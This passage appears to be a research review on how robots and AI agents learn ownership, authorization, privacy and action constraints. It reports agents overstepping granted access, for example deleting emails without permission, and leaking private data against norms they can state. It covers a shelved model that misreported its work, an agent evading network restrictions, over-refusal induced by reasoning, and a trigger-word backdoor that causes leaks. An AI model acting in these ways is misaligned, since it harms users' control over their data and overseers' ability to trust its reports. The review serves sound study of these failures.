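Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns owners and rules together, and ran it on Baxter, a two-armed robot. In their example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and somebody says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn from this that the mug is Casey's and that it must not pick the mug up because Casey owns it. The system stores three kinds of information separately: the probability that each person owns each object, a list of what it may do to particular objects, and general rules such as "don't throw away anything that has an owner". It treats any action that isn't forbidden as allowed.

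To guess the owner of a new object, the system compares it with objects that people have already claimed. It uses the object's position, its colour and the last time each person handled it. Each person has a separate classifier, so the probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, which allows shared ownership.

The system learns rules by starting with one that forbids an action on everything and adding conditions, such as "if Casey owns it" or "if it is red". It looks for conditions that cover the latest reprimand and as few permitted cases as possible. When somebody allows something that a rule forbids, the system adds an exception. People can also state a rule directly, and the system narrows the rule if it contradicts earlier permissions, because "Don't touch my stuff!" may only mean "while I'm using it".

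The system can also reason from rules back to owners, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{A owns it} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{A owns it})\,P(\text{A owns it})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

Suppose the only relevant rule forbids throwing away anything that has an owner. A robot gives a wallet a 0.3 chance of belonging to Alexis and, independently, a 0.2 chance of belonging to Blake. The chance that the rule covers the wallet is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. If somebody stops the robot from throwing the wallet away, the probability for Alexis rises to 0.3 / 0.44, or 0.68, and the probability for Blake rises to 0.2 / 0.44, or 0.45. But if the wallet is red and another rule forbids throwing away red things, the robot would have been stopped whether or not anyone owned the wallet, so neither probability changes.

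An unexpected reprimand could mean that the object has an owner or that the robot is missing a rule. The system uses a fixed cutoff to choose between these explanations. If more than 10 percent of people's instructions conflict with its rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise, it revises its guesses about owners.

Tan and colleagues simulated 20 coloured blocks, with five belonging to each of three people and five to nobody. The true rules protected all owned blocks from the bin, one person's blocks from being picked up, and red blocks from being collected. The system's rules predicted the following shares of permissions correctly:

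| What the system knew about owners | Permissions given for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every owner, with certainty | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Every owner, with 40 to 80 percent certainty | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

Allowing everything would have scored 58.3 percent. With little or uncertain information, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones, even when most of their predictions were right.

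After learning the owners of half the blocks, the system was 90 percent accurate about the rest. Always answering "not theirs" would have been right about 75 percent of the time, because each person owned only a quarter of the blocks. The simulation also placed each person's blocks close together, which may have made ownership easier to predict.

In a further test, the system had to collect or throw away all 20 blocks, and the simulation corrected it after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes on each task. A system that allowed every action would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away. After the collecting task, its rules were 97.5 percent accurate but its guesses about owners were only 34 percent accurate, because it was told about owners only when ownership affected what it was allowed to do. A robot can therefore learn what it may do without learning who owns most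 things.

When the real robot tried to throw away a red object, a user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left his other red objects alone and refused a second person's order to throw one away. When the second person claimed that object as exclusively his own, the robot accepted the claim and threw it away, so someone could have used a false claim to get the robot to throw away another person's object. The system also had no rules that involve time, so it couldn't represent borrowing, where permission ends when the owner wants the thing back.

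More recent robots gather better evidence. *Whose Is This?* (2026) describes a home robot that scores the likely owners of each object and, when it is uncertain, asks a question that would distinguish between the leading candidates. *COOL* (2026) tested how well a robot's memory system could reason about a simulated day in a shared office. Without records of people handling objects, its accuracy on ownership questions was only 33 percent. A plain language model given a snapshot of the database scored 0. However, a language model wrote the simulated day and the researchers checked it for plausibility, so the test can't show how reliably use indicates ownership in a real office, where people borrow one another's chargers.

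### Language models as judges of ownership

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 ownership disputes to 108 people in China and to 24 configurations of language models. In one dispute, a borrower pretends to own a music box and sells it to an unsuspecting buyer. In another, a hired worker digs up a jar of coins in somebody's field. In a third, a mother gives a couple money for a home they never buy. Respondents divided 100 points among the claimants.

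If one respondent splits the points 70 to 30 and another 40 to 60, 30 points would have to move to make the answers match, so their similarity is 0.70. The average similarity was also 0.70 between two people and between a person and a model, but it was 0.83 between two models, so the models varied much less than people did. The models also favored compromises more than people did, and with two claimants, the average evenness of their answers corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, compared with about 89 to 11 for people.

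The two groups can disagree sharply on particular cases:

| Dispute | Claimant | Points from people | Points from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person forges a sword from another's iron | The smith | Two groups, around 14 and 70 | Around 70 |
| A couple have shared a tent that one of them bought | The buyer | Two groups, around 51 and 100 | Around 70 |
| One person uncovers amber, a wave takes it and another picks it up | The later finder | Around 100 | Two groups, around 40 and 70 |

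Models also respond differently from people to changes in the story. When the material in a craft dispute changed from grass to gold, people gave the maker 43 fewer points and models gave 21 fewer. In disputes where others regarded a later holder as the owner, models gave the holder 16 more points than in disputes where others did not, while people gave 4 fewer. Overall, models' answers matched the spread of human answers best on disputes about who contributed to making or growing something, and worst on gifts and unauthorised sales, followed by finding things.

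The related disputes differ in several details, so we can't attribute these shifts to a single change of wording. Xiao and colleagues recruited people only in China and wrote the disputes in Chinese, so the results may not hold in other countries. Even within one country, there may not be a single correct answer for a model to learn. *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases* reports that American adults gave sharply opposed answers about some simple transfers and overestimated how much others agreed with them. Some seemed to judge by what people intended, and others by who physically had the object. These differences also predicted whether they thought it was acceptable to use, alter or destroy the object.

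The models' compromises are hard for a robot to act on, because it can't take 70 percent of a tent to one person's new home. If half the people think the buyer owns the whole tent and half think the couple own it equally, the robot should probably ask the couple.

### Staying within granted access

Similar questions arise for software agents, which are language models that can run commands, read files and send messages. A user's account typically gives an agent far more access than a task needs, so the agent may be able to delete an email without having permission to. Several benchmarks published in 2026 measure how often agents act without permission.

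In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 tasks. In their opening example, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some itself. They left the forbidden actions technically possible and made a simulated user available to answer questions. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three agent programs, at low and high reasoning effort. The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations of model, program and effort level. This may be an underestimate, because the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed for each task.

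Agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 percent) as at low effort (19.3 percent). In matched tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when a planted message told them to (17.6 percent). Defences against hostile instructions would therefore miss much of the problem.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, agent program, effort and subject area. Consulting the user may not have caused the difference, though, because agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to notice.

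Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks, each with an acceptable route and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. Most violations involved collecting data that the task didn't need. The results for six of the 13 models were:

| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed it without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
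| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

More capable models overstepped more, partly because a model that does little has few chances to overstep. Zhang and colleagues found no such relationship, probably because their four models were all fairly capable. *ScopeBench* (2026) tries to measure ability and restraint separately in security testing. Each agent first attempts a task without limits, then again in a separate trial with stated limits.

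These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues' automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had overstepped. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the highest rate, was one of the two models used for those trial runs. In a human audit of 20 tasks, the acceptable route was judged feasible in only 70 percent of them. Some violations may therefore have been hard to avoid, although in 86 percent of the tasks analysed at least one run completed the task without overstepping.

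### Knowing, recognising and acting

An agent may overstep because it doesn't know a norm, doesn't recognise that the norm applies, or recognises that it applies and goes ahead anyway.

Not knowing the rules seems to explain only part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed the scenarios for Cao and colleagues and listed the unauthorised actions in each, so it could evidently describe the violations, yet it took such actions in 57 percent of its own runs. But models do make mistakes about norms they have to discover for themselves. In *NormGym* (2026), models tried to work out hidden rules by interacting with others. Claude Opus 5 correctly worked out how a queue moved but added rules that didn't exist.

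*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on ordinary jobs, such as tidying a folder that also contained the only copy of some passwords. Each job came in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 0 percent of runs with the statement and 17.1 percent without it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model that the paper compared across agent programs. These results suggest that the agents could follow a stated limit but often failed to infer an unstated one. The statement may also have worked as a reminder, so the experiment doesn't prove that agents without it were unaware of the limit.

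The program around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, which was set to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 percent for three more permissive programs. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands but found little difference between programs, so the lower rate probably depends on how the program is set up. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that tests the same kinds of overreach, reports a rate of 19.5 percent across 10,000 runs.

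Labels can also help agents recognise limits. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) used 544 scenarios and 11 models to test whether agents choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that showing each tool's level of access made agents less likely to choose a powerful tool too early. Irrelevant labels in the same format didn't help. Adding an instruction to use the least access necessary worked better than the access labels alone.

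To find out whether a model acts on its own judgment, researchers have to record both the judgment and the action. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked small open models what a person in a story should do, then separately put each model in that person's place. In one story, a hospital worker can save her job by reporting an average waiting time of 29 minutes instead of the true 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that she should report the true figure, but in her place it entered the false one in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it acted against its own judgment in about one in five, more often than in matched stories without the pressure.

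The gap between judging and acting depended on how developers trained the model after its initial training on text. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the gap, but Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same starting weights, showed no detectable gap. The test may exaggerate the gap because the model could reason before giving its judgment but had to choose its action immediately.

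Reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced the gap in both models that showed it. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding on reasoning effort, since general effort may go into completing the task rather than considering whether an action is allowed. But reasoning also moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following a written rule even when doing so would harm somebody who wasn't present.

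Work on simpler tasks also distinguishes having information from acting on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies agents in text-based grid worlds and concludes that some failures come from how a model turns available information into action. *NormAct* (2026) applies this distinction to social norms by testing whether robot planners follow unstated norms, such as not taking an object without permission. A planner that describes the right behaviour passes only if its plan also follows the norm.

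### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also cited how the model reported its work to users.

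Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done. Mint adds that a different model was responsible for an incident on 20 September in which an agent got around network restrictions during training.

GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at persisting with difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that balancing this persistence against staying within permitted limits remains difficult. That fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the models that completed the most tasks also overstepped the most.

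These accounts give no failure rates and don't describe the tests in detail, so we can't tell whether the model failed to recognise its limits or recognised them and carried on. The inaccurate reports don't settle this, since a model can misreport its work by mistake as well as to hide something. If the model failed to recognise the limits, stating them more clearly might have prevented much of the behaviour, as it did for Claude Code, but this would probably have helped much less if the model knowingly ignored them.

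## How far language models' privacy judgments match people's

An agent with permission to open a file still has to decide who may learn what is in it. In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow by five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whoever the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may be passed on).

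*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an aid worker asks an AI agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra food rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. The agent's database also contains medical notes, including arm measurements that show which children are severely malnourished. All three people who compared two drafts of the email preferred the one without the notes, since the officer doesn't need them to deliver food.

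If the recipient were instead the nurse who treats these children, including the measurements would be appropriate, because the nurse needs them and leaving them out could harm a child. The aid worker would still be sending the same notes about the same families, on the condition that staff use them only to help the families. A filter that searches for medical terms would treat the two emails identically.

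### Turning flows into tests

ConfAIde, a 2024 benchmark, used situations described in text to show that language models revealed private information where people would not. PrivacyLens, from the same year, tested agents that use tools. In its 493 scenarios, models sometimes disclosed information while carrying out a task, against privacy norms they could state.

Fu and colleagues' benchmark, CI-Work, consists of 125 simulated office tasks in which an agent has to find information and send it to someone. The records normally contain four items the recipient needs and four related items they shouldn't see. If the agent sends three of the needed items and one of the others, its conveyance is 75 percent and its leakage is 25 percent. The task also counts as a violation, because the agent sent at least one sensitive item.

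Across nine models, all now old, the violation rate ranged from 15.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 percent for Grok-3. But DeepSeek-R1 conveyed only 53 percent of the needed items, compared with 95 percent for Grok-3, so DeepSeek-R1's low rate came partly from saying little. GPT-5 conveyed 93 percent, with violations in 27.8 percent of tasks.

*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests for both kinds of mistake with paired cases. For each of 1,026 images, GPT-4o invented one situation in which sharing the image is appropriate and one in which it isn't. For example, an event photographer may send a picture of a festival participant in traditional dress to a cultural archivist, but not to an employer screening job applicants. The purpose and setting change along with the recipient, so these pairs don't isolate the recipient's effect as the nurse example does. Each case comes in three formats: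 a list of the flow's parameters, a short story, and an agent task that stops just before the agent sends something.

Tamber and colleagues' benchmark, PrivacyAlign, has 1,350 scenarios, each with two draft messages written by models. In 3,516 annotations, 599 people marked whether each draft leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed, then said which draft they preferred and why. On the 200 test scenarios, GPT-5.5 leaked sensitive information in 23.3 percent of its responses and omitted needed information in 18.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked more often (34.1 percent) but omitted needed information less often (10.8 percent). Instructing GPT-5.5 to protect privacy cut its leak rate to 14.5 percent. These leak rates are higher than in ordinary use because the researchers kept only scenarios in which a model had already leaked.

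### How much people agree with one another

Any two of Tamber and colleagues' annotators agreed about whether a draft leaked 78.4 percent of the time. Some of this agreement is luck, which Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The statistic κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) measures agreement beyond chance, where p_o is how often two people agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Here p_o is 0.784. Annotators marked about 57.6 percent of drafts as leaking, and two people marking drafts at random at that rate would agree 51.2 percent of the time. So κ is (0.784 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

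On omissions, people agreed almost as often, 75.8 percent of the time, but κ was only 0.12. They marked 16.5 percent of drafts as omitting something, and marking drafts at random at that rate would produce 72 percent agreement. They saw only the story, the instruction and the two drafts, not the records the agent had searched, so they often couldn't tell what was missing. The low κ is therefore weak evidence that people disagree about what a message should include.

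### The average person and a particular person

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked a simpler question, how private a text seems. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, they had 677 people from 45 countries rate 250 texts, such as emails, reviews and forum posts, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Each person rated 20 texts, and each text received about 55 ratings. Thirteen language models rated the same texts.

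The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α (alpha), which also works when each person rates only some of the texts:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. As with κ, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, tried to get the same judgments from a model small enough to run on one's own computer, so that nobody has to send private texts to an outside company to find out how private they are. They had Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, rate about 200,000 texts, then trained a model with about 150 million parameters to reproduce its ratings. On the 250 texts that people had rated, the results were:

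| Comparison | α |
|---|---|
| Small model and the average human rating | 0.737 |
| Mistral Large 3 and the average human rating | 0.716 |
| Small model and one person at a time | 0.514 |
| Mistral Large 3 and one person at a time | 0.502 |
| Two people | 0.54 |
| All the people together | 0.39 |

The small model's ratings match people's average rating much better than two people's ratings match each other, but they match a single person's ratings slightly worse than another person's do. This is possible because averaging removes individual differences. If two people rate a text 1 and two rate it 5, a model that answers 3 matches the average exactly but matches none of the four people.

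Comparing the model's agreement with the average rating (0.737) to the agreement between two people (0.54) exaggerates the model's advantage, because a single person also agrees better with the average than with another individual. If each rating were a shared score plus a random personal deviation, an α of 0.54 between two people would imply an α of about 0.7 between one person and the average. The 0.54 is also rough, because pairs of participants had only 1.6 texts in common on average.

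The model's agreement also varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.265, so α was near 0.8 for some people and near 0.25 for others. An agent writing for someone it matches poorly would often misjudge what that person considers private. Meisenbacher and colleagues also found that agreement differed between groups, from 0.49 among North Americans to 0.31 among Africans. Models tended to rate texts as more private than people did.

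Loiseau and colleagues' model rates how sensitive a text is, not whether sharing it in a given situation is appropriate. It would give the malnutrition notes the same score whether they were sent to the logistics officer or the nurse. Loiseau and colleagues leave audience, purpose and setting to future work. An α of 0.737 is therefore not evidence that a model can apply contextual integrity.

Tamber and colleagues compared models' privacy judgments with people's on particular messages to particular recipients. They carefully labelled 60 drafts themselves and tested four recent models from OpenAI and Google against those labels. On leaks, the models' agreement with the labels averaged κ = 0.45, compared with 0.62 for the majority view of ordinary annotators. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the four models at 0.59, and its 0.03 gap from the annotators is too small to be meaningful with only 60 drafts.

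### Labels made by a model

PrivacyLens and many other benchmarks rely on a model to decide which information is sensitive. Tamber and colleagues object that such a benchmark measures agreement with that model, whose opinions may differ from people's. PrivacyLens used Mistral-7B, a small model from early 2024, to list the sensitive items in each scenario. In one scenario, a woman emails a fertility clinic the details it needs for her consultation. The list includes the dates she is available and her questions for the doctor, so an agent can score well on that scenario only by ignoring her request.

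Tamber and colleagues found similar problems with CIMemories, a benchmark that tests what an assistant reveals from its stored memories of a user. Its makers hadn't released their labels, so Tamber's team regenerated them with GPT-5.5, using the original script. Some disclosures that many people wouldn't make were marked as necessary in the new labels. In one case a job applicant had to tell a potential employer about a past violation over medication records, and in another an employee had to mention at a performance review that she had missed no work since becoming sober.

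GPT-5.5 had the lowest violation rate of the models tested on these labels, 2.6 percent, as expected given that the labels were its own judgments. But it included only 46.3 percent of the items it had labeled necessary, less than the 47.4 percent included by Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. Given this result, the labels seem unlikely to be a reliable standard.

Models also made the labels in CI-Work and MPCI-Bench, though people checked a sample. Three office workers judged 200 of CI-Work's items without seeing the labels. They agreed with the labels 82.5 to 95 percent of the time and with each other 81 to 88.5 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the labels are reasonable, but the program had already revised items whose intended label a model disputed, which probably removed many borderline cases of the kind common in real offices.

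For MPCI-Bench, graduate students rated 50 stories that GPT-4o had approved. In 92 percent of cases, the majority agreed with GPT-4o about whether the label fitted the story. The sample included only approved stories, so it can't show whether GPT-4o wrongly rejected others.

When a model judges a new message, PrivacyAlign also shows it the two earlier drafts for the same scenario, along with what each person marked and why. With these notes, the average κ between pairs of models rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks. This is weak evidence that the models judge more like people, since any shared notes would make their answers more alike. Agreement with the researchers' own labels is a better test, and it rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when the models saw people's notes on the other draft but not on the one they were judging.

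Researchers can also use the notes to train agents. Tamber and colleagues had a small model write four messages for each scenario. A second model, given the human notes, compared every pair of messages, and a message earned a higher reward the more clearly it beat the other three. Very short messages lost points, because otherwise the agent could learn to avoid leaks by saying almost nothing.

An earlier method, CI-RL, rewarded a model for using words on one list and avoiding words on another. GPT-4 wrote both lists, and in 28 of 729 cases it put the same value on both, such as "250 attendees" in a hotel booking. A model could also avoid the penalty by paraphrasing a secret. Training with the human notes raised the share of messages by Nemotron-3-Nano-4B that neither leaked nor omitted anything from 19.1 to 32.6 percent, while CI-RL's method raised it only to 21.9 percent.

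PrivacyAlign still depends on models in two ways. Models do the final scoring, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge. Models also filtered the scenarios, since people saw a scenario only if three models had unanimously judged that at least one of the drafts leaked. The data therefore probably contain few examples of any kind of violation that people recognise and models don't.

### Answers that change with the wording

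A request for a more thorough email shouldn't change which facts a person considers confidential. Fu and colleagues tested whether the same is true of GPT-5 by rewording its instructions. In one task, a manager asks the agent to send an employee a summary of problems with his code. When the manager also asked for a thorough summary with all relevant context, leaks and violations increased substantially, although the manager hadn't asked for anything confidential.

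In a third version, the user told the agent to mention that the manager had been considering delaying the employee's promotion. Instructions like this nearly doubled the violation rate. They are a less clear test of wording, because the user openly asks the agent to share the information, which raises the separate question of whether the agent should obey. In both versions, the agent leaked more while conveying less of what the recipient needed.

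The format of a question also affects the model's answers. In Wang and Zhang's tests, GPT-4o approved 93 percent of the appropriate flows when given only the list of parameters, 70 percent when given the same case as a story, and 87 percent when given it as an agent task. The story adds details, including something in the sender's records that would be inappropriate to share, so some extra caution may be reasonable, but the right answer about the image was the same in all three formats.

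Loiseau and colleagues got an odder result from their rating model. Hiding every detail that could identify someone in a set of court judgments cut the average privacy score from 3.25 to 1.39, as it should. But hiding 30 percent of the words at random raised it to 3.56, even though this also removed information. The researchers suggest that random gaps make a text incoherent but leave names in place. That explanation fits an unchanged score better than a higher one.

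### Verdicts and conduct

In privacy tests, as in the previous section, agents act against norms they can state. Wang and Zhang asked each model whether sharing the image in an agent task was appropriate, then had it finish the task. The first column of figures below is calculated from their reported accuracy and recall, using the fact that half the cases were appropriate and half were not.

| Model | Inappropriate cases it judged inappropriate | Inappropriate cases in which it disclosed the image |
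|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 95% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 56.9% |

Qwen3-VL-30B was among the best at judging these tasks and the worst at carrying them out. The models usually attached the image itself to a message, so the figures don't depend much on how one interprets a vague description. However, Wang and Zhang wrote the stories so that the image was useful for the job, which gave the models a reason to leak it.

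Prompting Mistral Large 3 to check the norms before acting cut its disclosures from 82.1 to 29.6 percent, and it still shared the image in 92 percent of the appropriate cases, down from 97.3 percent. This suggests that the model could make the right judgment but didn't normally use it when choosing an action. A general instruction to reason step by step cut disclosures further, to 8.6 percent, but only by making the model refuse nearly everything, so that it shared the image in just 13.4 percent of the appropriate cases.

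The same idea worked less well in CI-Work. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to consider the sender, the recipient and each item before acting, violations fell only from 27.8 to 22.1 percent, and conveyance also fell, from 93 to 85 percent. This may be because Wang and Zhang's agents had to assess only one image, while an office agent has to sort several items mixed together in long documents.

### Privacy collapse after fine-tuning

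Companies often fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that this can badly damage a model's privacy judgments even when the examples contain no privacy violations.

In one study, researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two equally useful answers to each of 3,000 requests to an office assistant. In one version the assistant used whatever emails and files it considered relevant, and in the other it asked the user first. The researchers fine-tuned six models on each version, then tested them on PrivacyLens, whose scenarios are unrelated to the training requests. Training on the first version cut accuracy by 70.2 percent on average and by 98.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini, while training on the second cut it by less than 1.5 percent.

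These drops are relative, so a model that starts at 90 percent accuracy and loses 70 percent of it ends up at 27 percent. The test offers a safe option and a leaky one, so guessing would score about 50 percent. A model that scores 27 percent is choosing the leaky option well over half the time, which confusion about privacy alone wouldn't explain.

Ordinary training data had a smaller effect in the same direction. The relative drops on PrivacyLens were:

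| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally supportive conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same conversations, with unrelated demographic details about the user added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| Customer support conversations | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Computer code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

School maths problems caused almost no drop (1.7 percent). The result for code is the most surprising, because the code involved no people. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general habit of treating any information they can access as fine to disclose. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it directly.

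The usual safety and capability tests would miss the damage to the models' privacy judgment. After training on the supportive or customer support conversations, the models' scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, changed by at most 2 percent, and their common-sense reasoning was as good as before or better. The damage can also be hidden on purpose. Goel and colleagues trained models to be over-helpful only if a prompt began with a certain trigger word, and these models behaved normally unless the word was present, when they leaked more private information.

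To see how fine-tuning had changed Llama-3-8B internally, researchers subtracted its average activations for leaky answers from those for safe answers, which gave a direction that separates the two. They compared this direction before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means unchanged and −1 means reversed. In the last layer the score was −0.75, while the equivalent direction for common-sense questions hardly changed. The comparison used only 50 scenarios and one small model, but the result agrees with the models' behaviour.

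Two remedies helped partly. Removing the 10 percent of training examples that pushed hardest against the safe direction reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop on the supportive conversations from 24.3 to 14.9 percent. Mixing the over-helpful office answers half and half with the cautious ones reduced its drop from 98.1 to 65 percent. Putting up to 256 over-helpful examples in the prompt, without training on them, did no measurable damage, so the problem seems to come from changing the model's weights.

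The models in these experiments ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, plus Llama-3-8B, so newer models may lose less accuracy. The main test was PrivacyLens, which has the labelling problems that Tamber and colleagues describe. A model that had become more willing to share would be marked wrong for sending the fertility clinic the information it requested, so some of the measured drop may be legitimate helpfulness. But this could explain the whole 70 percent drop only if PrivacyLens were wrong about most of its scenarios. Accuracy fell by 15 percent on average on CIMemories, which uses different labels, also made by a model, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the test.

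## Limits on action, learned from behaviour or written by hand

Fine-tuning changed what models disclosed even though nobody had edited a privacy rule, because the only limits were in the models' weights. Developers can instead keep a limit separate from the system it restricts, as a map of forbidden places or a list of forbidden actions. People can write the map or list by hand, or a program can try to infer it from the behaviour of people who already respect the limit.

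### Inferring a limit from a detour

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from detours. If we know what people are trying to do and they keep taking a longer route than necessary, something probably rules out the short one. The navigation penalties that robots learned from pedestrians discourage closeness, but a robot could still accept the penalty to save time. A constraint doesn't allow that trade.

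*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts with a model of the environment that has no limits and a known reward, such as a penalty for each step. As in the pedestrian model, the probability of a route is proportional to e^R, where R is the route's total reward. Forbidding a state, action or feature removes every route that uses it, which makes the remaining routes more probable. The constraint that best explains the data is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any observed route. The algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would barely improve the fit.

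Suppose people cross this room from the start to the goal:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | open | sleeping dog | open |
| Middle row | open | open | open |
| Bottom row | start | wet paint | goal |

They move one square at a time, never diagonally, and never enter a square twice. Each extra step makes a route ten times less likely. The program is given this information but not the locations of the paint and the dog. There are 11 possible routes. The direct one takes two steps, three routes take four steps, and the rest take six or eight.

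Ten people all go up, right, right and down, avoiding a painted square. Without limits, the model gives their route a probability of about 1 percent and routes through the square a total of 99 percent. When the algorithm forbids the square, the probability of their route rises to 97 percent.

Forbidding the dog's square as well would raise it to 100 percent. That is an improvement of 0.03 on Scobee and Sastry's scale, and their examples required at least 0.1, so the algorithm stops. A lower threshold would make the algorithm forbid the square, but it would do so even if there were no dog. If the square were free, only about 3 percent of people would cross it, so there is a 74 percent chance that none of the ten would. The data don't show the dog because nobody had a reason to go there. A robot that later has to get from the top left to the top right will go straight through the dog's square.

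Scobee and Sastry saw the same thing in a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. Their algorithm found forbidden squares, moves and features, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban.

### Forbidding whatever nobody did

Inferring too broad a limit is just as easy. Forbidding the painted square and the entire top row also gives the observed route a probability of 100 percent, so the data fit this limit and the correct one equally well. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination of states and actions may be forbidden, the best-fitting answer is always to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Adding constraints one at a time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm correctly found an obstacle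 in the middle but also marked three free squares.

The method also requires every demonstration to respect the limit. If 99 people walk around a flower bed and one cuts across it, the algorithm can't forbid the flower bed, because that would rule out a route somebody took. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax this requirement. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to systems with random outcomes, where it also estimates how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

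More varied demonstrations help with both mistakes. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) train two programs against each other in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. One earns as much reward as it can under the current limit, and the other revises the limit to penalise things the first program does that the expert doesn't. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. With demonstrations of only one of ten tasks, the method learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. With demonstrations of all ten, it roughly recovered the maze. Learning ten separate limits and combining them afterwards didn't work.

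Recovering a limit exactly takes far more data. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with one suitably different expert policy for every combination of state and action, which for the room above means 36. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal and prove instead that, with enough tasks, a program using the learned limit is nearly as safe as the expert on average over new tasks of the same kind. Rare tasks hardly affect that average, though. If a robot has to evacuate a building once in 10,000 tasks, it could break the limits that matter only in an evacuation and still be nearly as safe as the expert on average.

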